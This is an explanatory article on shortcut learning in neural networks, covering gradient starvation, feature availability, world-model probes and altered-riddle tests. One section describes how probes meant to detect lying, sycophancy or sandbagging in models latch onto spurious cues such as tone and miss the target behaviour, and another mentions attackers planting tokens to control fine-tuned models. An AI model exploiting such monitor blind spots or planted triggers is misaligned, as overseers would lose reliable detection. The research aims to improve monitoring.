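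The effect can set in abruptly. In one small demonstration, a network with 500 hidden units was trained to separate two interleaved crescents of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that followed their shape. With the points moved slightly to leave a narrow straight gap, the network used the gap and ignored the vertical direction almost entirely. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

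Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large scores, whereas ordinary weight decay penalises large weights. Scores then stop growing before the examples lose their influence, and the curved boundary returned on the crescents. But the remedy cannot help in the two-feature example when the cue is never wrong, because any loss that depends only on the score and the label pushes the two weights in the same 3-to-1 proportion. The cue therefore still supplies nine tenths of the score. Pezeshki and colleagues also point out that starvation can be useful, because ignoring weaker features prevents overfitting if the dominant one still works on new data.

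### Predictivity and availability

"Strength" in this definition mixes two properties: how reliably a feature indicates the label and how easily a network can extract it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call these predictivity and availability, and varied them separately in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They generated two hidden features for each example: a core feature whose sign matched the label 90% of the time and a shortcut that was no more reliable. They embedded both in a list of 100 numbers, multiplying the shortcut by a larger factor to make it more available. Because a statistically optimal classifier also relies somewhat on a correlated shortcut, they measured bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the optimal classifier's.

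When the two features were equally predictive, networks favoured the more available one. With a large enough difference in availability, they favoured it even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks had a stronger bias towards the more available feature. In an image version, where the features were the colours of a circle and a square, a standard classifier favoured the colour of the larger shape. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the animal does, which may help explain the reliance on grass.

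Hermann and colleagues also report that linear networks have no availability bias. Their result differs from the logistic example because their features were noisy, so no boundary separated the classes perfectly and the loss had a minimum at finite weights. At that minimum, a linear model gives the larger feature a smaller weight, which cancels any difference in size. Size matters in a linear model when training stops early, or when the classes are separable and the weights can grow without limit.

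Their theorem about linear networks does not rule this out either. It concerns how rescaling a feature changes the shape of the model's prediction. Under their approximation, a linear network's prediction can have only one shape, so rescaling cannot change it. Within that shape, two equally predictive features still contribute in proportion to the squares of their sizes, so features of sizes 3 and 1 contribute in a ratio of 9 to 1.

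For networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, they derived a formula for the trade-off between a feature's size and its predictivity. Let $a$ be the feature's size and $\mu$ the distance of each class's average from zero, which rises with predictivity. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger $a\mu$. The formula implies that the network is more sensitive to a cue that is right 85% of the time than to a core feature that is right 90% of the time once the cue is about 24% larger. The derivation relies on several approximations, and the difference between the features first appears in a ninth derivative, so it is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its strength.

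Outside such constructed data, availability is harder to separate from predictivity. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's availability in trained networks rose with its correlation with the true label.

### A proof for the XOR problem

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, followed a nonlinear network through training without assuming that its weights barely move. Each input is a list of $d$ values, all +1 or −1. The label is

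$$y = -x_1 x_2,$$

which is +1 when the first two values differ and −1 when they match. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) function, and neither value reveals anything about the label without the other. The third value is the cue. It equals $y$ except in a fraction $\lambda$ of examples, called the minority group. All the remaining values are noise. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and stochastic gradient descent trains both layers on fresh examples at every step.

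In a very short first phase, each unit's weight on the cue takes the same sign as the unit's output weight, which requires some cue weights to pass through zero. The cue weights then grow exponentially. The weights on the XOR signal also grow in proportion to their size, but the steady push that starts their growth is weaker by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, because the cue alone predicts the label and neither half of the signal does. By the end of this growth phase, the network's prediction equals the value of the cue on almost every input.

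Most of training is still to come, and the signal might be expected to catch up. It does not, because the network now classifies the majority group with a comfortable margin, $\bar{\gamma}$, and the main term in the signal's growth shrinks by a factor of $e^{-\bar{\gamma}}$. This is gradient starvation in a network that learns its own features. The cue keeps growing, more slowly, according to

$$\Delta w_{\text{cue}} \approx \eta \, w_{\text{cue}} \left(1 - \lambda - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\bar{\gamma}}}\right),$$

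where $\eta$ is the learning rate. As $d$ increases, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority group. The network has by then seen enough examples to learn XOR if the cue had been absent.

The proof requires $\lambda$ to be much smaller than $1/\log d$, so the share of exceptions must shrink towards zero as inputs get longer. If the share stays constant, the bracket in the equation eventually turns negative and the cue's weight starts to fall, much as it did after step 50 in the logistic example. In simulations with 100 inputs and enough exceptions, some units then picked up the XOR signal, while others kept the cue. LaBonte and Muthukumar support this with an idealised calculation for a single unit, but they don't prove it for the network. In that calculation, if the signal starts at 0.01, it takes almost five times as long to overtake the cue when the exceptions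 are cut from 10% to 1%.

These results bear on three common remedies:

- Just Train Twice trains a network briefly, then trains another with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. It assumes that networks learn the cue before the signal, which the theorem confirms for this model. It also needs the first network to run until the cue dominates, since earlier mistakes would not single out the minority group.
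- Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the last layer, on the assumption that the earlier layers contain both features. The simulations with a constant share of exceptions support this. Under the conditions of the proof, the signal is so weak that retraining the last layer would have little to work with.
- Balancing discards majority examples, which raises $\lambda$. The theory predicts that the network will then acquire the cue more slowly.

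### Feature contamination

All these accounts begin with a cue that predicts the label. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, proved that a network can fail under distribution shift even when the background features are independent of the label. In their model, core features determine the label. The background features take values between 0 and 1 in both classes during training and between −1 and 0 in the shifted data, while the distribution of the core features stays the same.

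ReLU units learn the background even when it does not help distinguish the classes. Early in training, each unit comes to respond mainly to one class. Take a unit that is active for every cow and for no camel, in pictures whose background brightness averages 0.5 for both animals. The cow pictures push up the unit's weight on brightness. The camel pictures would push it down equally hard, but the unit outputs zero for them and so receives no gradient. The average push is therefore $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.5 = 0.25$ instead of zero. In a linear network, every unit responds to both classes and the pushes cancel, so Zhang and colleagues could prove that linear networks do not have this problem.

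The unit now responds only when the sum of brightness and shape is above zero. When brightness turns negative, the sum may fall below zero, and the unit then stops responding to cows altogether. The error goes to zero on the training distribution but not on the shifted data. Brightness is not a spurious feature under the conditional-independence definition, because it carries no information about the label in either setting. Removing correlations from the training data would not prevent this failure.

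Zhang and colleagues developed this theory after an experiment with CLIP, an image model whose representations hold up well under distribution shift. They trained new networks of the same design to reproduce CLIP's representations. The copies performed about as well as CLIP on familiar data, but on shifted versions of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, they closed only about half the gap between ordinary networks and CLIP. Spurious correlations in CLIP's representations cannot easily explain the remaining gap, because they should have hurt the copies and CLIP to a similar degree. Contamination is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it in deep networks is indirect. Units in the copies did respond selectively to a few classes, and less selectively after a shift. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that a network trained on diverse data keeps background features but represents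 them more linearly, which would stop those features from switching off the units that carry core features.

### From small networks to language models

None of these theorems describes a language model in training. The proofs about simplicity bias, XOR and contamination concern networks with a single hidden layer. The theory of gradient starvation allows more layers but assumes that training hardly changes the network's internal features. All of them involve a choice between two labels, whereas a language model chooses among many thousands of possible next tokens (words or word fragments), and a cue that works perfectly in one kind of sentence may fail in another.

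An ideal learner abandons a cue after a certain number of exceptions, but the gradient depends on the share of examples that are exceptions. A thousand times more data with the same 5% of exceptions would therefore leave the first two gradients in the logistic example at 1.35 and 0.5. More data helps if it allows longer training, makes exceptions harder to memorise or contains a larger share of them.

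Attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different positions in a text, has biases of its own. *Do Neural Models Prefer Their Submodels?* (2026) tested a tiny attention layer that tends during training towards a rank-one solution, in which a matrix of weights reduces to a single direction. The layer moved towards this solution rapidly without softmax, the function that turns attention scores into proportions, and more slowly with it. The data, labels and starting weights were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the attention function. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) analysed layers with several attention heads, which are parallel copies of the operation. The heads begin to pick out different patterns only after an early stage in which they do not specialise.

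The order in which a model learns features also depends on the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows that under ordinary gradient descent with very small steps, attention without softmax learns one head at a time while the others stay near zero. A simplified version of Muon, a newer optimiser, removes this bias. That would not necessarily make a model less prone to shortcuts, because a model that learns several features at once may also learn several cues at once.

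Initialisation and activation functions can also change the bias. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reports earlier findings that the scale of a transformer's initial weights affects whether it learns a general solution or memorises. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) examined untrained networks with random weights and traced part of the preference for simple functions to architecture. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced ReLU with activation functions learned for particular tasks. The replacements favoured more complex functions and performed better in some cases of shortcut learning.

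## Training experiments that set one cue against another

The theorems on learning order concern small networks and features with simple formulas. To see which of two features a larger network relies on, researchers train it on examples in which the features always agree, then test it on examples in which they disagree. They can also vary how often the features agree while keeping everything else the same, and so attribute any difference in the results to that change.

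The design became well known through image classifiers. In a 2019 paper, Robert Geirhos and others gave photographs of one object the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Classifiers trained on ImageNet mostly labelled that picture "elephant", while people nearly always labelled it "cat". Texture and shape agree in almost all ordinary photographs, so training had done little to favour shape over texture. The researchers then trained a classifier on pictures repainted in random styles, where only shape still indicated the object, and it came to rely mainly on shape.

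### Thirty-seven features of text

The 2026 study of feature strength that provided the earlier example of Spanish code and English prose applied the design to 37 features of text, each with two values. Some features are mechanical, such as whether a passage is all in capitals or contains the planted word "walnut". Others are stylistic, such as formal or casual wording. A few concern conduct, such as whether the passage contains lies, harmful advice or agreement with a user's false claim (sycophancy).

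The researchers could build suitable data for 663 of the 666 possible pairs. They trained on each pair in both orientations (Spanish code against English prose, then English code against Spanish prose), for a total of 1,326 contests. One language model wrote most of the passages, using the same topics for both classes, and a second checked that each passage had the intended values.

The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. One method, fine-tuning, adjusted all the model's weights until it gave the right label, X or Y, after each passage. Another left the model unchanged and trained a linear probe on its activations, averaged over the passage.

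### One score per feature

This example of the scoring uses invented probabilities. A model has learned to answer X for Spanish code and Y for English prose. Given Spanish prose, it answers X with a probability of 0.98, so the log-odds in favour of language are $\ln(0.98/0.02)$, or 3.9. Given English code, it answers Y with a probability of 0.90, so the log-odds are $\ln(0.90/0.10)$, or 2.2. The average is 3.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) in favour of language over code.

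Chess ratings reduce each player to one number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts the result of a game between them. The study does the same with features. It looks for a strength $s$ for each feature such that

$$\text{margin of } A \text{ over } B \approx s_A - s_B,$$

and finds the 37 values that best fit all the measured margins. If code beats hedging by 2.0 nats in another contest, the scores predict that language will beat hedging by 5.0, or odds of about 150 to 1.

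When one feature beat a second and the second beat a third, the first also beat the third 98.4% of the time with fine-tuning and 99.7% with probes. This consistency was not guaranteed, since language could have beaten code and code beaten hedging while hedging beat language. The researchers also left out each pair in turn, recomputed the scores from the remaining pairs and used them to predict the winner. The predictions were correct for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. Differences in length, topic or paragraph layout predicted the winner little better than chance.

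The ranking was also similar in other models. On a sample of 100 pairs, the probe ranking had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the rankings from four other models, the largest with 32 billion weights. For fine-tuning, the correlations were between 0.82 and 0.92. Language and leetspeak, which replaces some letters with digits, were among the strongest features, and both are visible throughout a passage.

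### Monitors that learn the wrong feature

Lying, sycophancy, harmfulness and references to being an AI were among the weakest features. This matters to developers who want to detect bad behaviour in another model with a classifier, because their examples of that behaviour may have something else in common. For example, a developer might be able to produce examples of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, only through an elaborate artificial procedure. A probe trained on them may learn to recognise the procedure and miss a model that sandbags on its own.

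One test paired lying with emotional tone. To make the lying as obvious as possible, the researchers made every sentence in the lying passages a blatant falsehood, such as a claim that clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause the tides. The fine-tuned model still classified the passages by tone. It put an entirely false passage with a flat tone in the unemotional class by a margin of 5.6 nats, or odds of about 270 to 1. Used as a lie detector, it would have missed that passage and flagged a truthful one about the human skeleton because of its emotional wording.

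Exaggerating the losing feature helped it somewhat under fine-tuning, moving the margin by 3.7 nats on average and reversing 58% of the contests that had been close. With probes, the margin moved by 0.22 nats on average, and only one of 663 contests reversed.

Adding training examples that break the correlation worked better. If code is the intended feature, for example, the developer can add Spanish prose, labelled as prose, and keep English code for the test. Across the 663 pairs, this moved nearly every result towards the intended feature by 10 to 20 nats, and 69% of the classifiers got the remaining combination right. It usually failed when the classifier had previously favoured the unwanted feature by more than about 12.7 nats, and most of these cases involved behaviours such as lying. A failure doesn't prove that the classifier still uses language alone, since the rule "Spanish and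 code" also fits all three kinds of training passage and misclassifies English code.

The researchers also added smaller numbers of counterexamples, and the absolute number of counterexamples mattered more than their share of the data. An ideal learner would behave the same way, but this isn't strong evidence that fine-tuning is close to ideal, because a classifier trained until it fits every example would also depend less on proportions.

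### Why probes follow the larger feature

A short calculation from the study accounts for much of what the probes did. Suppose that language shifts a passage's averaged activations by $+a$ if it is Spanish and $-a$ if it is English, and that code shifts them by $+b$ and prose by $-b$. The average Spanish code passage then differs from the average English prose passage by $2(a+b)$, and a simple linear probe scores passages along the direction $a+b$. Spanish prose lies at $a-b$, so its score is

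$$(a+b)\cdot(a-b) = |a|^2 - |b|^2.$$

If the score is positive, the probe gives Spanish prose the label for Spanish code. The probe therefore follows language whenever language shifts the activations further than code does, even if both features are easy to read from the activations. For example, if language shifts them by 3 units and code by 2, the score is 3² − 2² = 5. The measured strengths closely matched this account, even for unusual features such as a planted random string.

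The formula gives the same result if the training data are English code and Spanish prose. Fine-tuned models were less regular. They learned to label passages by mood when the confident passages were happy and the hedged ones sad, but by confidence when the pairing was reversed. In about 40% of the fine-tuning runs that set nearly equal features against each other, the model ended up giving the same label to almost everything.

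Fine-tuning also gave planted words more weight than their effect on the average activations would suggest, perhaps because attention can pick out a single word. *LoRA Users Beware* (2025) gives leftover markup and templated prompts as examples of such words in real datasets, and warns that an attacker could plant tokens to control a fine-tuned model later.

### Naming the intended feature

Developers can also name the intended feature in the prompt. One prompt, for example, asked the model to classify each passage by how many specific figures it contained and to ignore everything else. Combined with fine-tuning, naming a feature made the model rely on it more in the large majority of cases, including most of those where the model had previously favoured the competing feature. However, the model relied less on some of the strongest features, such as leetspeak, when the prompt named them.

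The instruction hardly affected the probes, although it came before the passage, where the model could take it into account. The activations on the passage barely changed, so a probe trained on them had little new to learn from.

The researchers repeated the safety-related tests on Qwen3.6-27B, a model about 16 times as large. All the safety features became stronger under fine-tuning, harmfulness most of all, and naming worked well even for lying. The small model may therefore have had trouble with lying partly because it lacked the facts needed to sort passages by truth. Probes on the larger model still generally responded less than fine-tuning did.

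However, a fixed instruction can itself become a cue. *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* examines a related technique, in which the training prompt asks for an unwanted behaviour so that the model will not show it elsewhere. It warns that any constant pattern in the training data, such as a system prompt or a repeated phrase, can teach a model to behave a certain way only when that pattern is present. A classifier might likewise follow the named feature only under the original instruction, so a developer should also test it with the instruction reworded or removed.

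### How far to trust the ranking

The study's author is about 80% confident that the overall story is correct, but thinks at least one conclusion is probably wrong. AI tools ran most of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The author worries most about how the passages were generated, because they were only spot-checked. A script applies leetspeak without error, but a language model has to write the lies, and any inconsistency in them would make lying look like a weaker cue than it is.

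Datasets in which two features always agree are also unusual. Natural text has many features that agree to different degrees, and nobody knows how many counterexamples a large corpus contains for each. When the researchers tested six competing features instead of two, the fine-tuning and probing results partly differed on which features were strongest. Developers can use the feature strengths to decide which confusions to look for, but not to predict what a large model learned from ordinary data.

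### Easy features take up more of the representation

Probes may follow whichever features move a network's activations most, so it is useful to know whether those features are also the most important to the network. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this by training networks to compute several features at once instead of choosing between them. Each feature had its own output and was independent of the others, so all of them mattered equally to the task.

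In the simplest experiment, a small network received 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. The network learned the easy feature almost at once and the hard one slowly, but by the end of training it computed both perfectly on new examples.

Lampinen and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each feature explained. Let $\phi(x)$ be the layer's activations on input $x$, minus their average, and let $\hat\phi(x)$ be the best linear prediction of them from one feature's value. The feature's share is

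$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } |\phi(x) - \hat\phi(x)|^2}{\text{average of } |\phi(x)|^2}.$$

If the easy feature shifts the activations by 3 units either way and the hard one shifts them by 1 unit in a perpendicular direction, the easy feature accounts for 90% of the variance and the hard one for 10%, although both can be read from the activations without error. In the trained networks, the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance than the hard one. Its share kept growing while the network was learning the hard feature, long after accuracy on the easy feature had reached its maximum.

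Networks usually learn simple features first, so Lampinen and colleagues separated simplicity from learning order by training some networks on the hard feature first. This narrowed the gap between the two features' shares of the representation, but the easy feature still took up more. Similar biases appeared in transformers and image networks, though some combinations of architecture, optimiser and task weakened or reversed them. In transformers, features that the model had to output earlier also took up more of the representation.

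These biases can mislead anyone who studies a network through its most prominent activity. Researchers often inspect a layer by plotting the two directions in which its activity varies most. For one of these networks, the plot showed two clean clusters, defined entirely by the easy feature. A researcher who saw only that plot might conclude that the network had learned nothing else, although it was also computing the odd-or-even rule perfectly. The calculation for probes implies that a probe trained on examples in which the two features agreed would also tend to follow the easy one.

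### Testing for a world model

A different way to find out which solutions a network tends towards is to give it too little data to determine a new task and see how it extrapolates. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, call their version an inductive-bias probe. It tests, without reading activations, whether a pretrained model extrapolates as though it tracked the underlying state of some world, such as the position of the pieces in a game.

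Their simplest world is a line with five positions. An agent starts at position 1, and each token moves it left, moves it right or leaves it in place. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2, so a model that tracks position should treat them alike in any task that depends only on position. The test has five steps:

1. Choose the states that matter, here the five positions.
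2. Assign each state a random label, 0 or 1, and make a dataset of 100 sequences labelled accordingly. Do this 100 times with new random labels.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model on each dataset.
4. Collect every copy's predictions for the same set of new sequences.
5. Check how often the copies give the same label to two sequences that end in the same state, and how often they give different labels to two that end in different states.

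The two checks in the last step give separate scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both are necessary, because a model that always answered 1 would treat identical states alike but fail to distinguish different ones. All the pretrained models made only legal moves on the five-position line, but a transformer scored 0.48 for treating identical states alike and 0.68 for distinguishing different ones. The LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

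Vafa and colleagues also tested models trained on move lists from the board game Othello, where the state is the board. They compared these with networks that had no pretraining, and trained both kinds on new questions about the board, such as which colour has more tiles. The table includes Mamba-2, a design that carries a running summary of the sequence instead of using attention:

| Othello model | Treats identical boards alike | Distinguishes different boards | Accuracy on which colour has more tiles |
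|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no pretraining | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75% |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.70 | 0.62 | 96% |
| Mamba-2, no pretraining | 0.47 | 0.90 | 82% |
| Mamba-2, pretrained | 0.65 | 0.69 | 97% |

Pretraining did not help the transformer at all on the first two measures, but it greatly improved accuracy on the new question, so the model must have learned something useful about the board. This mismatch may be partly because the test assigns labels at random, so two boards that differ by one tile can have opposite labels. A tendency to give similar boards similar labels lowers a model's score on this test, although it helps with most real questions.

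Vafa and colleagues suggest that the models group boards by which moves are legal next, since that is all pretraining required. The pretrained transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a Mamba model to output the whole board, it often got tiles wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves.

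### Orbits without gravity

Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by a force. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer trained only to predict orbits would also learn about the force. They trained a model with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, giving it the planets' positions at regular intervals. On new systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

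For the inductive-bias probe, the state was the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The model did badly, often making similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

A more direct test was to fine-tune the model to predict the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. With 1% of the true forces in our own solar system as training data, the model predicted the rest poorly. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of systems and searched for a short formula that matched its predictions. They did this for five random samples, which they called galaxies, and got five different formulas. Three did not include distance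 at all. The same search recovered Newton's law all five times from the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true state.

A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so no model could infer the mass from the positions. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two true force values from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and again did not recover the law. These controls make the failure to recover it convincing. The conclusion that the model applies a different law to each galaxy is less certain, because all five formulas came from the predictions of one fine-tuned model. If those predictions were poor, a formula search could fit their errors differently in each sample.

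A small version of the force test was also run on three commercial models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received the positions in five solar systems and ten force values per system, with no indication that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, but this is weak evidence of what the models knew about physics, because part of the task was to guess what the numbers meant.

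The method also requires researchers to specify the right world model in advance. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa presents the method as a way to test models on problems with known answers. Success on those problems would justify more trust in a model's predictions where the truth is unknown.

### Did fine-tuning erase the physics?

Two replies from February 2026 dispute what the orbit result means. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning damaged the knowledge it was supposed to measure. They repeated the experiment but left the pretrained model unchanged and trained a linear probe on its activations to predict the force. On 50 test sets outside the training distribution, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the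 raw positions and 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned model.

A plausible cause is that every system in the fine-tuning data had a star of the same mass, so the data covered far less than the pretraining data. After fine-tuning, the neurons that had changed most carried less information about speed and distance, but no less about mass.

Fine-tuning can also overstate what a model had already learned. Internò and colleagues tested models of a supernova that had never learned to predict the explosion well. A linear probe found almost no information about the explosion's energy in the best of them, but full fine-tuning produced predictions with a correlation of 0.71. The model had evidently learned the task from the fine-tuning data.

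Internò and colleagues showed that the orbit model contained information about force, which is weaker evidence than showing that the model used it to predict orbits. In the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, a probe could read the easy feature with at least 98% accuracy even from an untrained network. A correlation of 0.91 leaves at least 17% of the variation in force unexplained, and the formula that Internò and colleagues extracted contains an extra term alongside $1/r^2$. Both findings about the orbit model can be true, because its activations may have carried a rough signal of force that fine-tuning on narrow data did not build on.

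### Kepler or Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the model was trained. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. The tokens start with random internal vectors, so at first the model has no information about which bins are close together. Even after training, the best linear prediction of position from these vectors had an $R^2$ of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Without accurate positions, a model will have difficulty computing distance, and therefore force. Later layers could correct some of this error, which may be why Internò and colleagues found a clearer signal deeper in the network.

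Liu and colleagues trained new models on plain numerical coordinates, with noise added so that small errors would not build up. What these models learned depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, probes recovered the force better than the dimensions, and the $R^2$ for force rose to about 0.999.

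The reason is visible in the equation of motion. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is roughly

$$r_{i+1} \approx 2r_i - r_{i-1} + \text{acceleration} \times \Delta t^2.$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of the sun. A model given two positions has too few to fit an ellipse, so it has to work out the acceleration. A model given 100 can fit the curve and continue it, which made long-range predictions more accurate because noise in any one position mattered less.

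In this setting, fitting an ellipse is not a shortcut based on a spurious correlation, because a single planet does follow an ellipse. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the force-based model would work far outside its training data, but their set-up gives a reason to doubt this. Every simulated sun had the same mass, and two positions are not enough to reveal a different mass, so the force-based model must have that mass built into its weights. It would compute the wrong force around a heavier sun, whereas a model with a longer history would at least have the information to adjust.

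## Behavioural tests that change the surface of a task

Most of the orbit experiments needed access to a model's weights or activations. With a commercial model, outside researchers can usually only change the question and compare the answers. They can keep the task and change its surface, for instance by renaming the people in a word problem. The right answer stays the same, so the model's answer should too. They can also keep a familiar surface but change the task so that the right answer is different. A model that relies on a memorised answer or a cue would then still give the old answer.

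Researchers need both designs because a model that always gave the same answer would pass the first kind of test. The inductive-bias probe has two scores for the same reason.

The best-known early test is HANS, from McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen's *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). It tests natural language inference, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. "The doctor paid the actor" shares nearly all its words with "The doctor was paid by the actor" but does not follow from it. Classifiers of the time usually labelled it as following. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned school maths problems into templates and found that models became less accurate when only the numbers changed. Adding an irrelevant remark cut accuracy by up to 65%. Yuan and colleagues (2024) built Shortcut Suite, a set of inference tasks with six kinds of planted shortcut.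 Larger models were more likely to use the shortcuts when they answered directly, but less so when prompted to reason step by step.

### Riddles with the trick removed

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) collected 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. An example is the riddle in which a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is named Sunday. If he rides out on Monday instead, the story still sounds like a riddle but needs no trick. Nine models each answered all 60 problems ten times, and 100 people answered six problems each.

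They also tested the models' memory by supplying the first 40% of each genuine riddle and asking for the rest word for word.

| | Riddles recited almost exactly | Genuine riddles answered correctly | Altered riddles answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
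| Average of all nine models | | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | | 50.5% | 80.5% |

After a statistical adjustment for differences between riddles, the altered scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are 30.1% and 91.1%.

When the models got an altered riddle wrong, they had looked for a trick 90.8% of the time. Memorisation seems to be part of the reason. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. But memorising a riddle does not always cause the error, since Gemini 3.1 Pro recited as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and answered most of the altered versions correctly.

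The reversed scores make the comparison with people look more informative than it is. Participants already knew the riddle in only eight of 600 trials, and Fascendini and colleagues excluded those trials, so the participants had no stored answer to mislead them. People who do have a stored answer make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", although the ark was Noah's.

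Some of the altered riddles are also ambiguous. Fascendini and colleagues planned to accept one answer per problem but found other answers that were logically valid, and the figures above count those as correct. The answer key still has oddities. One riddle mentions a railroad crossing and includes the question, "Can you spell that without any R's?" The trick is to spell the word "that". The altered version calls for a spelling without any T's, and the key's answer is that "that" contains a T. This answer relies on the same trick, but the key lists it as literal reasoning.

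A further objection is that expecting a trick is sensible, because nearly every riddle online has one. Fascendini and colleagues reply that the models still failed to check whether the problem needed one. This reply is sound for the cowboy problem. An ideal learner would also start out expecting a trick, but the word "Monday" removes the contradiction that the trick resolves. The reply is weaker for problems that end "How is that possible?", since people rarely ask this about something ordinary.

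None of the models used a thinking mode, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The scores are therefore for quick answers, and other studies suggest that thinking makes a large difference.

### Questions with essential facts removed

A more drastic way to change the task while keeping its surface is to delete the information the answer depends on. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) did this with CLADDER, a 2023 program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. A typical question might state that 20% of people recover without a drand 45% recover with it, then ask whether taking the drug increases the chance of recovery. Comparing the two numbers is not enough in general, because the people who take the drug may be younger and more likely to recover anyway. Each question therefore also describes which factors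 influence which.

Clarke and colleagues found that comparing the first two numbers in many of CLADDER's questions almost always gives the right answer, after allowing for whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". A random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, scored 87% across all question types using only superficial features of the text. Copies of CLADDER's data have been online since 2023, so newer models may have learned such patterns in training.

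Deleting the background and the description of causes from the questions lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Without some or all of the probabilities, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

This shows that CLADDER is a poor test of causal reasoning, but it is weaker evidence about how the models answered the original questions. Someone who understood causation but had to answer without the description of causes would also compare the two numbers. A better test would change the description so that the right answer changed, and check whether the models' answers changed with it.

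The models did no better than chance (48.6% to 52.2%) on CounterBench, a newer test with similar wording. Clarke and colleagues take this as a sign that what the models learned from CLADDER does not generalise. But the random forest trained on CLADDER scored 79.1% on CounterBench. If the frontier models relied on the same patterns as the forest, they should have done well there too. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that the models seem to use something else, so leaked data is a plausible but unproven explanation for their high scores on CLADDER.

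The paper's most direct evidence of surface sensitivity comes from deleting one word fragment at a time. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all of 100 runs, but removing "hard" from "hard-working" reduced its accuracy to about zero. On a nearly identical question about different things, it was right only 8% of the time, and several equally trivial deletions raised that to almost 100%.

### Nested sentences

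One example of the first design is to change a sentence's content but keep its grammar. In "The bicycle that the car that the truck hit bumped fell over", the truck hit the car, the car bumped the bicycle and the bicycle fell over. A reader can work this out from the grammar, by pairing the last noun with the first verb and moving outwards, or guess it from what usually happens to bicycles. Guessing fails for "The bicycle that the airplane that the train pedaled past whistled at taxied", where the bicycle taxied.

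Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, wrote 360 such sentences, half plausible and half not, with one to six levels of nesting, and 9,720 questions about them. They tested three models from early 2025, with and without thinking. Without thinking, the models did about equally well on both kinds of sentence at the first two levels. From the third level on, they did better on plausible sentences, by an average of more than nine points at the sixth level.

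These are the scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at six levels of nesting:

| Questions | Plausible, no thinking | Implausible, no thinking | Plausible, thinking | Implausible, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (who did what) | 80.9% | 43.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |
| Medium (counting and indirect references) | 55.7% | 57.4% | 84.1% | 71.0% |
| Hard (chains of events) | 18.0% | 15.6% | 58.8% | 60.8% |

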